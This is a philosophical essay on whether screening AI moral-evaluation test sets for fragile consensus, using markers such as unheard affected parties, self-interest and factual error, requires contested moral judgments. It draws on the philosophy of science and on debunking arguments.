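# Do the warning signs of fragile moral consensus presuppose contested moral judgments? Screening test cases for AI moral judges

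## Screening moral test sets for agreement that may not last

An AI moral judge is an AI system whose verdicts on moral cases people might rely on. It may advise somebody deciding about a parent's care at the end of life, or act on a user's behalf and have to recognise when an action would wrong someone. People want evidence that its verdicts are sound before they rely on it. To get that evidence, researchers usually test the system on a moral evaluation set, which is a collection of moral cases with an expected answer for each, and count how often the system gives that answer. Certification means declaring an AI moral judge trustworthy because it did well enough on such a set.

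An examiner in arithmetic can calculate the expected answers, but no method of working out moral answers is generally accepted, so examiners often use cases on which people already agree. There is a decent argument for this. An examiner who picks one answer to a disputed case takes a side, but when nearly everyone gives the same answer, the answer key depends much less on who wrote the test. A judge that gets such cases wrong also has a defect most people would recognise.

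People have agreed on many moral judgments that their descendants came to reject. One response is to look for features that suggest an agreement may not last, and to leave cases with those features out of the test set. This helps only if someone can identify the features without first taking sides in the moral disputes at issue, and it is far from obvious that anyone can.

### Judges ahead of their time

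An examiner in a slaveholding society might assemble 100 cases on which respectable opinion agrees. Ninety concern matters such as promises, theft and cruelty to neighbours. The other ten concern slavery, such as whether one must return a runaway or whether an owner may sell a child away from its mother, and the answer key gives the slaveholders' view. A judge that echoes local opinion would score 100, while an abolitionist who shares her neighbours' views on everything else would score 90. With a pass mark of 95, the examiner would pass the first judge and fail the abolitionist, whose score would be the same as that of a judge who is plainly wrong about ten cases.

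Slavery is the best-known example of a reversal, in which most people come to reject a moral verdict that most once accepted. In a 2010 Washington Post article, *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah recalls that men once regarded beating their wives and children as a father's duty, and that American states denied women the vote within the lifetimes of his readers' grandparents. A moral test set based on agreement in any of those settings would have had the same defect.

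Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discerning What Matters* that a system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would also reproduce their common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. A mathematics examiner would catch these mistakes, because the correct answers do not depend on what most people think. An agreement test, by contrast, uses the popular answer as its key, so a system gains marks for repeating any error that everybody shares.

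Being lenient toward all dissent would not solve the problem. Most judges who reject a firm moral consensus are probably just mistaken, and no one could fail a test that excused every departure. Appiah concedes that it can be hard, at the time, to tell a movement such as abolition from one such as Prohibition, which later generations came to think misguided. He also recalls Boston's Watch and Ward Society, which burned books, and the societies for the suppression of vice, which campaigned against claret, contraceptives and frank novels. Their members, too, thought the moral opinion of their day was too lax. Nor does a reversal prove that the earlier verdict was wrong. Econlib (2013) remarked of future critics that "Maybe we're right and they're (going to be) wrong", so predicting a reversal is a different task from detecting an error. The examiner needs some way of telling in advance which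 agreements are shaky.

### Appiah's signs and the three markers

In his article, Appiah describes three signs that a practice is heading for condemnation, each drawn from the history of slavery. First, people have already heard the arguments against the practice. The case against slavery had been around for centuries before abolition. Second, the practice's defenders tend to avoid moral counterarguments and invoke tradition, human nature or necessity instead, as when they asked how anyone could grow cotton without slaves. Third, its supporters engage in what he calls strategic ignorance, avoiding truths that would force them to face what they are part of. People who ate the sugar and wore the cotton did not think about how these goods reached them, which is why abolitionists circulated detailed illustrations of slave ships and accounts of the suffering below decks.

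He then applied the signs to the present. In the version The Capital Times (2010) published, he argued that American prisons show all of them, because everybody already knows that the waste of life there is troubling, defenders of the conditions cite costs and administrative difficulty, and the public prefers not to look at the details. GOOD's *What's the Present Day Equivalent of Slavery?* lists his other candidates as industrial meat production, the isolation of old people in institutions, and the treatment of the environment.

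This was a newspaper article and should carry no more weight than one. Appiah reasons from practices that people came to condemn, and he does not count those that showed the same signs but were never condemned. There must be many of these, since people defend all sorts of harmless customs by saying that they have always done things that way. Without that count, nobody can say how often the signs give a false alarm. Other writers also found the signs easy to apply to causes that Appiah had left out. For example, Crisis Magazine's *What's Headed to History's Dustbin* declared that abortion "perfectly fits these criteria".

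Appiah's signs are also hard to apply to an evaluation set. They describe how a public argument over a practice goes, often over generations, while an evaluation set holds short cases, each with a tally of answers. Its builder needs fragility markers that can be checked case by case. These are features of a moral consensus that suggest it may later be overturned. Three candidate markers concern who agrees and what those people believe.

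One warning sign is that affected parties went unheard. In the moral sense of the term, an affected party is a being whose interests count and whom the practice affects. If an examiner asks only the free inhabitants of a slaveholding town about slavery, their agreement leaves out the enslaved people, who have the most to say against the practice.

Another warning sign is that the people who agree have a self-serving interest in the verdict, meaning that they benefit from it and so have a motive to accept it whether or not it is correct. Planters had such an interest in judging slavery permissible, as did, to a lesser degree, anyone who bought cheap cotton.

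The last marker is factual error, which applies when the agreement rests on a false belief about a relevant fact. A relevant fact is a non-moral fact that bears on whether a moral verdict is correct. For example, a town might approve of slavery partly because its people falsely believe that enslaved people are content or barely feel the whip.

All three warning signs rest on the idea that agreement counts as evidence when many people with different stakes and different information reach the same answer. It counts for much less when the likely objectors are missing, when those present would have agreed anyway, or when they all reason from one false premise. Such agreement is also less likely to last, because the conditions that sustain it can change. The excluded may gain a hearing, the trade may become unprofitable, or the facts may come out.

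The markers partly overlap with Appiah's signs. Strategic ignorance combines a self-serving interest with a missing fact, as when the buyer of slave-grown sugar stays uninformed because knowing more would work against his interests. An appeal to necessity often shows that the speaker has a stake in the practice. But no marker covers how old the arguments against a practice are, and none of Appiah's signs directly covers whether the people subjected to it had a say.

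### How screening would work

Screening means removing from an evaluation set the cases whose consensus shows fragility markers. Before screening, an examiner would build an ordinary agreement test. She would collect cases, put each one to perhaps a few hundred people, and keep those where the share giving the most common answer is above some threshold, say 90 per cent.

Next, the coder, the person or system that decides whether a marker applies to a case, asks of each surviving case whether affected parties went unheard, whether those who agree have a self-serving interest in the verdict, and whether the agreement rests on a mistake about a relevant fact. The examiner then drops the flagged cases. She needs a rule for how many markers are enough to drop a case, because requiring only one will shrink the set much faster than requiring two. Finally, she scores the AI moral judge on the remaining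 cases.

In the slaveholding town, a perfect coder would flag only the ten slavery cases. The abolitionist then answers all 90 remaining cases as expected and passes, as does the echo. Screening has removed the penalty on the abolitionist but gives her no credit for being right about slavery, and the test no longer covers slavery. Anyone who thinks the certificate does cover it will trust the echo on the subject where its judgment is worst.

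Real coders will make mistakes, and a little algebra shows how much these matter. Let the set contain *N* cases, and let later generations reverse the verdict in *k* of them. A judge who dissents on exactly those *k* cases scores (*N* − *k*)/*N* before screening. Suppose the coder flags *a* of the *k* cases and also *b* of the others. The judge's score becomes

(*N* − *k* − *b*) / (*N* − *a* − *b*),

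which is higher than before only if *a*/(*a* + *b*) is greater than *k*/*N*. In words, the discarded pile has to contain a larger share of doomed verdicts than the whole set does. Take the 100 cases again, with ten doomed. If the coder discards 20 cases and six of them are doomed, the abolitionist gets 76 out of 80, or 95 per cent, and just passes. If only one of the 20 is doomed, she gets 71 out of 80, a little under 89 per cent, which is worse than if nobody had screened anything. Discarding cases at random would on average leave her where she was.

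So a poor coder can harm the judges that screening is meant to protect. No examiner can calculate *a* at the time, because nobody yet knows which verdicts will not last. She has to trust the markers and the coder's reading of them. Counting answers is clerical work once she has decided whom to ask. The coder's questions are harder, because each depends on a word (affected, self-serving, relevant) that people with different moral views may apply to different cases.

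### How current evaluation sets choose their cases

The ETHICS dataset, a standard early benchmark released by Hendrycks and colleagues in 2020, left out scenarios on which its annotators disagreed too much. Researchers have since taken several approaches. The best overview is *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026), which reviews 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models.

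Convenience and academic tradition seem to explain much of what they found. Researchers take cases from psychological questionnaires, philosophers' thought experiments such as the trolley problem, online forums, paid crowd-workers and, increasingly, language models themselves. Artificial dilemmas appear in 37 of the papers and staged everyday scenarios in 24, while only 14 use real-world cases. The sets range in size from eight vignettes in medical ethics to more than 97,000 variants of the trolley problem. In all but one of the papers, the model has to give a verdict, and 52 of them, three-quarters, compare its judgments with a reference standard, ranging from crowd-workers' votes to expert opinion.

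Snoswell and colleagues think this reliance on reference answers is a mistake. They argue that reasonable people can disagree on most moral problems above a certain level of complexity, so there is no ground truth to match outside extreme cases. They would rather ask whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it can justify them, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are reasonable. This would help a judge who dissents on a disputed question. It would help the abolitionist less, because somebody has to decide where the acceptable range ends, and in a slaveholding town that range might well exclude only her. According to the survey, no paper had yet tested for an acceptable range in this sense.

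*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures how much people agree about 1,618 moral dilemmas. The dilemmas come from 22,451 posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. A language model rewrote each post in neutral terms, and the researchers kept only the 7.2 per cent that the model did not trace to the forum in any of three attempts. Each dilemma has about 32 human judgments, for a total of 51,776. Consensus on a dilemma ranges from 0.5 (an even split) to 1.0 (unanimity), and the dilemmas fall into five bands of almost equal size.

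The researchers then gave each dilemma to language models as many times as there were human judgments, and compared the shares of "acceptable" verdicts. Where consensus was above 0.9, the models came close to the human figures. As consensus fell, the gap widened, reaching about 0.34 for the GPT models on the most evenly split dilemmas, and even the best models often gave one dominant answer where people were divided. These models are old now, and newer ones may do better, but the pattern should worry anyone who certifies judges on agreed cases. Models already reproduce what people say on those cases, so a high score could come from a sound moral judge or equally from a model that only repeats common opinion.

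The consensus score also does not show why people agree. A dilemma may score 0.95 because the answer is plain or because the commenters share a blind spot. Russo and colleagues record the topic of each dilemma and the age and gender that some users disclose, and they warn that the forum attracts people who are online and happy to discuss their lives in public. They do not record whether commenters had a stake in the verdict. The poster also tells only one side of the quarrel.

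Much of the work of 2026 responds to a different worry, that models may give acceptable answers for the wrong reasons. In Nature that year, Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguished moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them on the basis of the considerations that matter. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of a co-author's university, they want test questions to be new, because models have already absorbed the published ones and the commentary on them. They also want examiners to vary each case, changing some details that matter morally and others that do not. For example, a lie to one's spouse becomes more acceptable if it conceals a surprise party, but not if it is told on a Monday.

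There is evidence that the choice of cases affects how language models compare with people. Kilov and colleagues tested six models on twelve vignettes from published datasets, and none did significantly worse than members of the public on any of five aspects of moral reasoning. But on twelve new scenarios the researchers wrote, which buried the morally important details among unimportant ones, several models did significantly worse than people at picking those details out.

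New cases do not protect against a shared error, though. In a slaveholding society, a new case about slavery would have received the same answer as the old ones. Varying the details of a case does not help either if the examiner is wrong about which details matter, and a slaveholding examiner would have thought skin colour mattered. Haas and colleagues acknowledge that morality varies between cultures, and suggest an international effort to build evaluations specific to each. If the prevailing opinion in a culture supplies the answers, each evaluation will mark people wrong for rejecting that culture's errors, as a slaveholding society's evaluation would have done to abolitionists.

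Other researchers score a model's moral analysis instead of its verdict. In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) pair each moral scenario with a rubric listing the points a good analysis should cover, and an automated grader checks a model's response for each one. The set has 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 expert-written criteria, according to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*. A dissenter can do well on such a test if the experts thought of the considerations that move her, but they may not have. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had language models write rubrics for the same scenarios. They then compared the two sets of rubrics on the 100 scenarios where the human rubrics seemed to have the most points of their own. Even there, the models' rubrics had 2.26 times as many considerations that the human rubrics lacked as the reverse. Not all of these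 extra considerations are good ones, and another language model helped count them. Still, an expert rubric can omit reasonable considerations, and a response earns no credit for raising them. The abolitionist would have had the same problem with any rubric that omitted the interests of the enslaved.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) goes further and proposes measuring competence from structural conditions, without a human baseline. Such a test cannot penalize anyone for disagreeing with human answers. Certification would have to settle whether it could penalize a slaveholder whose views are coherent.

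None of these selection methods screens for fragility, and no published moral evaluation set appears to have been screened for it. Researchers filter out wording that gives the answer away and posts that a model might have memorised, and some sort their cases by level of agreement. The nearest thing to a fragility marker in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues is an objection they attribute to Talat and colleagues, that the crowd-workers who supply the answers do not represent the people affected. The natural response to that objection is to recruit different people, whereas screening would drop the case. Nobody seems to have built a screened set, so there are no figures on how often two coders would flag the same cases or how many cases would remain. The argument over screening therefore has to start from what the markers mean.

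## What makes a judgment theory-laden, and when that makes a test circular

A coder who flags the slaveholding town's verdicts on slavery must already think that enslaved people's interests count. Otherwise she would not see the absence of their opinions as a problem. Her judgment is theory-laden, which means that nobody can make it without relying on some theory, in this case a moral one. Her moral views help determine which cases stay in the set, and those cases determine which judges pass, so a pass may show little more than that the judge agrees with her.

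Philosophers of science have argued about a similar difficulty since the 1950s. They have some good answers, but not all of these work as well for moral tests as for thermometers.

### Theory-laden observation

The term comes from Norwood Russell Hanson, who wrote in 1958 that "seeing is a 'theory-laden' undertaking" because what people already know about a thing shapes how they observe it (quoted in *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)*, 2011). In his best-known example, Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watch the dawn together. Tycho, who believes that the Sun goes round the Earth, sees the Sun climb, while Kepler, who believes that the Earth turns, sees the horizon drop away from a stationary Sun. Thomas Kuhn took up the idea in 1962, holding that what people see depends on their training as well as on what is in front of them.

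The same goes for instruments. A nurse who reads 39 degrees off a thermometer and concludes that her patient has a fever relies on claims about how the thermometer responds to heat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009), if those claims were false, that would undermine her use of the reading even if she had never thought about them. In this sense all observations are theory-laden.

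Many philosophers of science no longer regard this as a defect. Relying on a background theory does no harm if the theory is correct, and a number in a notebook is useless to someone who lacks the theory needed to recognise it as a temperature. But people have good grounds for trusting thermometers, because they can check whether a mercury thermometer agrees with one that uses alcohol or a gas. A coder who wants to check her view that pigs matter has no comparison that is as easy to make.

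### From thermometers to coders

Brophy (2009), in *Moral Intuitions in Reflective Equilibrium*, applies the idea to ethics. He imagines Sue, who comes across Peter kicking a dog and is horrified at once. She does not work out her verdict from a principle, but it may still depend on her understanding that dogs are sentient, so it is not free of theory. Brophy does not think this disqualifies moral intuitions, since scientific observations are theory-laden too.

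Sue's background belief concerns a fact about dogs. A coder needs factual beliefs too, but she also needs a moral one. Suppose a set contains a case about keeping hens in small cages, and 95 per cent of respondents find the practice acceptable. To decide whether affected parties went unheard, the coder has to know whether hens suffer in cages and decide whether their suffering counts. Biologists can help with the first question but cannot settle the second. A coder who thinks hens' suffering does not count can accept everything the biologists report and still keep the case in the set.

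A theory-laden judgment need not be contested, however. Almost everybody now agrees that enslaved people's interests count, so a modern coder who relies on that view takes no side in a live dispute. A critic of screening therefore has to show that coders rely on disputed moral views, and that these views affect who passes.

Brophy proposes something close to screening. Before building a moral theory, he would discard intuitions that arise under conditions prone to error, and he claims that philosophers can do this in "nontrivial and noncircular ways". One of these conditions is emotionality, but he also thinks that emotion sometimes makes an intuition more credible. Sue's horror might be clouding her judgment, or it might be drawing her attention to the dog's pain, and whoever screens her intuition has to decide which. That seems to require some view about whether the dog's pain matters.

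### The circularity argument

The case against screening can take the form of an argument in five steps.

1. A certificate is worthless if somebody chose its cases by assuming the moral views under test.
2. The markers choose the cases.
3. To apply the markers, a coder must judge who is affected, who is self-serving and which facts matter.
4. Those are contested moral judgments.
5. So the certificate is worthless.

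Step 2 overstates the coder's power. She can remove cases but cannot add any or change an expected answer, which limits how much she can change a score. Suppose a judge dissents from the consensus on *d* of *N* cases and the coder flags *f* cases, where *f* is no larger than *d*. The judge scores (*N* − *d*)/(*N* − *f*) if every flagged case is one where it dissents, and (*N* − *d* − *f*)/(*N* − *f*) if every flagged case is one where it agrees with the consensus. The difference is *f*/(*N* − *f*), so with two flags, the coder's choice of cases can change a score by 25 percentage points in a set of ten, but only by about two in a set of 100.

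The reasoning also has a gap. In step 4, the coder relies on contested moral judgments, whereas step 1 is about relying on the moral views under test. These are not always the same, because a coder might hold a disputed view that makes no difference to any judge's result. The critic therefore has to add that the coder's disputed views are among those on which the judges differ, which is plainly true in some tests.

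### One test, two coders

A hypothetical test has ten cases, each with a firm consensus, and a pass mark of 85 per cent. Cases 1 and 2 concern farm animals, and the consensus is that the way farmers treat them is acceptable. Cases 9 and 10 concern abortion, and the consensus is that it is also acceptable. The other six deal with lying, theft, promises and the like.

Judge J1 rejects the consensus on cases 1 and 2 and accepts it on the rest. Judge J2 rejects it only on cases 9 and 10. Without screening, each scores 80 per cent and fails.

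Coder A thinks that farm animals are affected parties and that nobody took their side when the examiner collected answers, so she flags cases 1 and 2. J1 then gets eight out of eight and passes, while J2 gets six out of eight, or 75 per cent, and fails by a wider margin than before. Coder B thinks the same about foetuses, so she flags cases 9 and 10, and the two judges' results swap.

It helps to add a third judge, J3, who rejects the consensus on cases 5 and 6, which are about promises.

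| Cases flagged | J1 (dissents on farm animals) | J2 (dissents on abortion) | J3 (dissents on promises) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8/10, fails | 8/10, fails | 8/10, fails |
| 1 and 2 (coder A) | 8/8, passes | 6/8, fails | 6/8, fails |
| 9 and 10 (coder B) | 6/8, fails | 8/8, passes | 6/8, fails |
| 1, 2, 9 and 10 | 6/6, passes | 6/6, passes | 4/6, fails |

J1 and J2 give the same answers in every row, and whether they pass depends entirely on who did the coding, but J3 fails regardless of who did it.

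J1 gets no credit for its view of farm animals, just as the abolitionist got none for her view of slavery. But coder A has relied on a moral view to excuse one dissenter and penalise another, who may not share that view. J2's supporters could fairly object to that, and J1's supporters could make the same objection to coder B.

### Two kinds of circle

In the plainest kind of circular argument, the conclusion is one of the premises. An examiner who declared J1 trustworthy about farm animals for passing coder A's test would come close to this, because the only thing in the procedure that supports J1's view of farm animals is coder A's view of them.

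It is also circular to use a method to establish that the same method is reliable. The philosopher William Alston called this epistemic circularity. For example, a man might trust his memory because he remembers it being right in the past. His premises describe those past occasions and don't state that his memory is reliable, but he is justified in believing them only if it is. His argument won't persuade anyone who doubts memory altogether, but checking his memory this way can still be informative, because he might remember many occasions when it was wrong.

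Every test of moral judgment that people write is epistemically circular. An unscreened agreement test relies on its respondents' moral judgment, and an expert rubric relies on the experts'. If step 1 ruled out tests for this kind of circularity, it would rule out all of them, and the critic would have an argument for moral scepticism rather than a specific objection to screening. Step 1 is convincing only where the coder assumes the particular view on which someone wants to certify a judge.

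The worst case is a coder who flags every case on which she rejects the consensus, so that the key keeps only answers she accepts. A judge then loses marks only for dissenting on cases where the coder does not, so any judge who dissents only where she does scores 100 per cent, whatever her opinions are. If a language model flagged cases in this way and an examiner then tested the same model on the rest, it could not fail.

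An examiner can check for this fault by asking the coder for her own verdict on every case before the coding starts, then counting how many of the flagged cases are ones where she disagreed with the consensus. If she disagreed in all of them, she may have flagged them because of her disagreement and not because of the markers. It is a better sign if the coder also flags verdicts she accepts, for instance in a case about evictions where she agrees with the majority but notices that only landlords replied.

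A scientist who excludes data needs a reason other than that they disagree with what she expected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching drops of oil, and on 16 April 1912 he was pleased enough with his second drop to write "Publish" beside the data. He then calculated the charge, found that it did not match his other results, and wrote "Won't work". He never published the result or explained why he had left it out. The markers are meant to give a coder an independent reason to exclude a case, but they do so only if she would also apply them to a consensus she likes.

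### Independence and the chance of failing

Theory-laden observations don't always favour the theory under test. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Observation* (1998), Peter Kosso points out that scientists have often used observations to disconfirm theories. He suggests that the theory behind an observation may be different from the theory it tests, and that this independence can keep the test from being circular. A doctor who measures whether a drug reduces fever relies on the physics of thermometers, which doesn't make the drug any more likely to work.

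Given this reply, part of the ten-case test still works. Coder A's view of farm animals has no obvious connection to promises, so J3's failure in her test is fair evidence about J3. But the same view determines J1's result, so that result is not fair evidence about J1. Whether the test is independent therefore depends on which judge is being tested.

Independence is harder to secure in ethics than in medicine, because a single moral principle can bear on every case in a set. Someone who thinks that only suffering matters will care about hens, and may also approve of breaking a promise when keeping it would hurt more people. If coder A holds that principle, her views on animals and her views on promises have the same source. An examiner can get some idea of how far this matters by having coder B code the set separately and seeing whose results change. (How to combine the two sets of flags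 is a further question.)

In *Theory-ladenness*, Ioannis Votsis considers similar experiments, in which people with different theories are put in conditions that make them rely as far as possible on bare observation. If their judgments converged, that would lend some support to the idea of theory-neutral observation, but it would not explain why they converged. This is a serious gap for coders, who might agree because they share a moral assumption. Every coder in a slaveholding town, for example, might agree that the examiner had heard everyone who mattered, because they all assumed that enslaved people did not matter.

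Even when the two theories overlap, a test may still provide evidence if what is being tested could fail it. Suppose a physicist uses a mercury thermometer to test the claim that everything expands when heated. The thermometer works only because mercury expands, but she can still refute the claim with water, which shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4°C. In coder A's test, J1 could have failed by getting promises and theft wrong, but it could not have failed on farm animals, so its pass is evidence only about the other eight cases.

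Experimenters can also check their observers. Hans Pettersson's assistants watched a screen for the faint flashes of particles striking it, and reported flashes from elements where Ernest Rutherford's assistants had seen none. James Chadwick, a colleague of Rutherford's, visited the laboratory and, without telling the assistants, switched the equipment between its normal state and one in which no particle could reach the screen. They reported flashes at nearly the same rate either way, which discredited their data.

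An examiner could similarly test a coder by slipping in two versions of the eviction case, one in which only landlords replied and one in which tenants replied too. A coder who says in both that affected parties went unheard is not basing her answer on who replied. This test would expose a careless or partisan coder, but not an honest one who flags the case about hens because she sincerely believes that hens count as affected parties.

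### Rini's regress

Flagging a case is a form of what philosophers call debunking. Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, use the word for an argument that a belief rests on bad grounds. Such an argument leaves open whether the belief is true, so someone who accepts the argument should withhold judgment. Similarly, an examiner who flags a case drops it from the set and does not reverse its expected answer.

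Kumar and May divide such arguments into an empirical premise and a normative one. A coder might argue that the planters approved of slavery mainly because they profited from it (the empirical premise), and that profit is a poor guide to right and wrong (the normative premise). She concludes that their approval is unjustified. Historians can support the empirical premise but not the normative one.

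Regina Rini makes the general point in her Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Morality and Cognitive Science*. Psychologists have reported that people condemn bad behaviour more harshly when they sit at a dirty desk. Experiments can reveal this influence, but they cannot show that it distorts people's judgment. That conclusion also requires judging that a dirty desk makes no moral difference, which is itself a moral judgment, though a very easy one. Selim Berker makes a similar point about the factors that debunkers call morally irrelevant.

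Rini turns this into a challenge to debunking in general, and Yeo (2020) works through it step by step in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments*. His example is an experiment by Liao and colleagues on a version of the trolley problem called Loop. A trolley is heading for five people. Someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will hit one person, but the side track loops back, so the trolley would still kill the five if that one person were not there. People's verdicts on Loop depended on whether they had read another case first. A debunker concludes that these verdicts do not track the moral truth.

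Rini asks how the debunker knows that moral truth does not depend on reading order. She thinks he has generalised from particular moral judgments, because he cannot accept that any act is wrong when read about first and permissible when read about second. These judgments are his basis set. If they resemble the ones he has just discredited, they may have the same fault, and he ought to check them. To do so he needs further moral judgments, which also need checking. Rini compares him to someone who wants to find out whether a cat can spot spiders, but who seems to need the same ability himself.

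Coders face the same challenge. A coder who flags the planters' verdict relies on her own moral judgments, which nobody has screened. A second coder could screen them, but then a third would need to screen the second coder's judgments.

Yeo has several replies, and some of them suit coders well. One is that people can sometimes show that a judge is unreliable without knowing the right answers. He imagines two boxes, one red and one green. One holds a spider and the other a dust ball, and each has a hole so that a cat can see in. An onlooker cannot tell which box holds the spider. Over many trials, the cat pounces on the red box about half the time and the green box the other half. If the contents never switch and the cat always pounces when it sees a spider, the onlooker can conclude that the cat is bad at spotting spiders.

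A coder might reason in the same way about self-serving interests. If landlords say an eviction is fair and tenants say it is unfair, she can tell that at least one group is wrong without taking a side. She has to assume that the correct verdict is the same whoever is asking, but people on both sides could accept that. Hardly anyone disagrees about the cases in an agreement test, however, so she would have to look for this contrast elsewhere, perhaps by comparing a town that profits from a practice with one that does not.

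Another reply is that the basis set only has to be free of the fault that the debunker alleges. Yeo notes that in an experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues, verdicts on a different trolley case did not change with the order of presentation, so a debunker could start from those. Similarly, a coder who accuses the planters of self-interest should not own a plantation, and anyone can check whether she does. It is harder to show that a coder who alleges that affected parties went unheard is free of the same fault, because she could overlook a group herself without knowing it.

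Yeo also argues that a regress would weaken a debunking argument without destroying it. Let the debunker's normative premise gain 0.1 units of justification. This lowers the standing of the target judgments by some fraction *D* of that amount. Because the basis set resembles the targets, its standing falls too, by a fraction *S* of their fall, and it then passes a fraction *B* of its own loss back to the premise it supports. The premise ends up with a gain of

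0.1 − (0.1 × *D* × *S* × *B*),

which is zero only if all three fractions equal 1. If *D* is 0.5, *S* is 0.7 and *B* is 1, the premise keeps 0.065 of its 0.1. Yeo goes round the loop only once. Going round again helps the debunker a little, because a weaker premise does less damage to the targets, and so to the basis set. If the effects settle down, the gain is 0.1/(1 + *DSB*), which never falls below half of the original. Nobody can measure these fractions for a real argument, so the formula shows only that some doubt about a coder's own judgment need not cancel her reasons for flagging a case.

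Yeo's last reply is the most useful for screening. Optometrists rely on their own eyesight when they test other people's, and nobody thinks they should stop. But a patient might reasonably ignore an optometrist who was drunk. Yeo tentatively proposes that debunking works when people are more justified in trusting the basis set than the judgments under attack and their trust in the basis set also passes some minimum level.

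By that standard, a modern coder can justifiably flag the slaveholders' verdicts, because she has far better reason to believe that enslaved people's interests count than to believe anything a planter said about slavery. Coder A is in a weaker position because her view of farm animals is about as controversial as J1's dissent, and most people in her society would say that they have better reason to trust the consensus. She may still be right and have excellent arguments, but an examiner who wants a certificate that those people will accept cannot expect them to rely on Coder A's judgment.

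The regress also has limits, which Rini points out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where she traces the basic idea to Henry Sidgwick. It has most force against people who think moral judgments aim at independent truths. Someone who wants only to make her moral beliefs consistent may be able to ignore some of it. The regress also assumes that the judgments a debunker relies on have the same causes as the ones she attacks, which is partly a question for psychologists.

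### The debunker's dilemma

Kumar and May think that debunkers usually run into difficulty because they target too many moral beliefs at once. To debunk a large class of moral beliefs, a debunker has to find a cause that is both clearly defective and a main basis for all of them, and the causes she finds tend to meet only one of these conditions. A change of wording is clearly a bad reason to change one's mind, but it does not often have that effect. Kumar and May cite a meta-analysis in which roughly 80 per cent of the intuitions subject to such effects stayed the same. Stray feelings of disgust have at most a small effect on moral judgment, and that effect may vanish once researchers correct for publication bias. Evolution has certainly had a large influence on moral beliefs, but partly by giving people a concern for fairness and for the suffering of others, and it is not obvious that those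 concerns mislead anyone.

Coders face a similar choice when they decide how broadly to read a marker. Everybody has an interest in not being robbed, and this is a large part of why people agree that theft is wrong. A coder who counts that interest as self-serving has identified a main basis for the agreement, but hardly a defective one. She could instead reserve the label for people who make money from the practice. Financial gain is a more suspicious motive, but when 95 per cent of a population agree, it is unlikely to explain why most of them do.

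Kumar and May recommend smaller targets. They think debunkers should take two similar cases that people judge differently, find out what explains the difference, and ask whether that factor matters morally. Their example is Frank, who condemns dog fighting but doesn't object to factory farming. If he discovers that he treats the cases differently only because dogs are familiar to him and farm animals are not, he should stop treating them differently, since familiarity is morally irrelevant here.

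This does not tell Frank which of his two beliefs to give up. Kumar and May make the same point about a study of parole judges, who granted roughly 65 per cent of applications after a meal and close to none just before one. Commentators often infer that hungry judges are too harsh, but the figures fit equally well with well-fed judges being too lenient. (Kumar and May add that one study would not be enough to support either claim.)

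A coder could use this method on cases 1 and 2. If the people who approve of the farming practices also condemn dog fighting, she can point to a tension in their views without appealing to any theory of her own about animals. She still needs the moral premise that familiarity makes no difference, but J1, J2 and most of the respondents would probably accept it. However, if she claims no view about which of the two verdicts is mistaken, she has no reason to flag one and keep the other. A set that contained a case about dog fighting would then lose that case too, even though almost no one doubts the answer.

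She also has to describe the difference correctly, which Kumar and May warn can be difficult. Someone who approves of affirmative action for black applicants but not for white ones may seem to be responding to skin colour, which sounds irrelevant. If he is responding to a history of mistreatment, the difference looks much more relevant. A defender of factory farming could similarly deny that familiarity explains his judgments, and say that dog fighting is worse because the spectators enjoy the suffering, whereas a farmer would happily do without it. Psychologists might be able to find out whether this is why people judge the two cases differently, but they could not tell the coder whether it is a good enough reason.

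## Who counts as an affected party

Suppose a town wants to dam its river, and 95 per cent of the people an examiner asks think this is permissible. The dam will lower the water, kill most of the trout and ruin the crops of farmers downstream, whom the examiner did not ask. A coder checking whether any affected parties went unheard will certainly list the farmers. She may hesitate over the trout and will probably leave out the river, although the dam affects the river most.

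### Three senses of "affected"

In the causal sense, a practice affects anything it changes, which can include a river. People often mean something narrower, that the practice affects a being with interests, whose life can go better or worse because of it. In the moral sense, those interests must also count, meaning that people ought to consider them when deciding what to do.

A hydrologist can tell the coder what the dam will change. To decide whether trout have interests, the coder needs evidence about what trout can feel and a view about what an interest is. If only things with feelings have interests, an oak has no interests, but if anything that can flourish has them, an oak has an interest in rain. The evidence may also be inconclusive. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) point out that it is unclear whether a fetus, a patient in a persistent vegetative state or the computer Watson has a mind,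 and that measures of brain activity do not settle the question. And as with caged hens, no observation could show that a trout's interests count.

The coder needs the moral sense of "affected party", which covers beings whose interests count. Philosophers say that such beings have moral status. If she used the causal sense, she would have to flag every case, because every practice changes something that nobody consulted. Either the coder or an examiner who gives her a list therefore has to decide which beings have moral status before the coding can start.

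Deciding who counts as an affected party is often easy. When a case concerns adults who break promises to one another, everybody agrees that all of them count, and the coder only has to check whom the examiner asked. In the ten-case test with coders A and B, the difficult cases were those about farm animals and abortion.

Even among adults, though, not every interest counts. A burglar has moral status, and the rule against burglary deprives him of income. But if the examiner asked no burglars about the rule, the coder is unlikely to say that an affected party went unheard. Presumably she thinks that his interest in stealing gives him no claim to a hearing. That is also a moral judgment, although few people would dispute it.

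### The all-affected principle

Democratic theorists face a similar problem when they ask who should have a vote. People cannot settle this by voting, because they would first have to decide who may vote on it. A popular answer is the all-affected principle, that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces the idea to a maxim of Roman law, and many theorists have taken it up since Robert Dahl discussed it in 1970.

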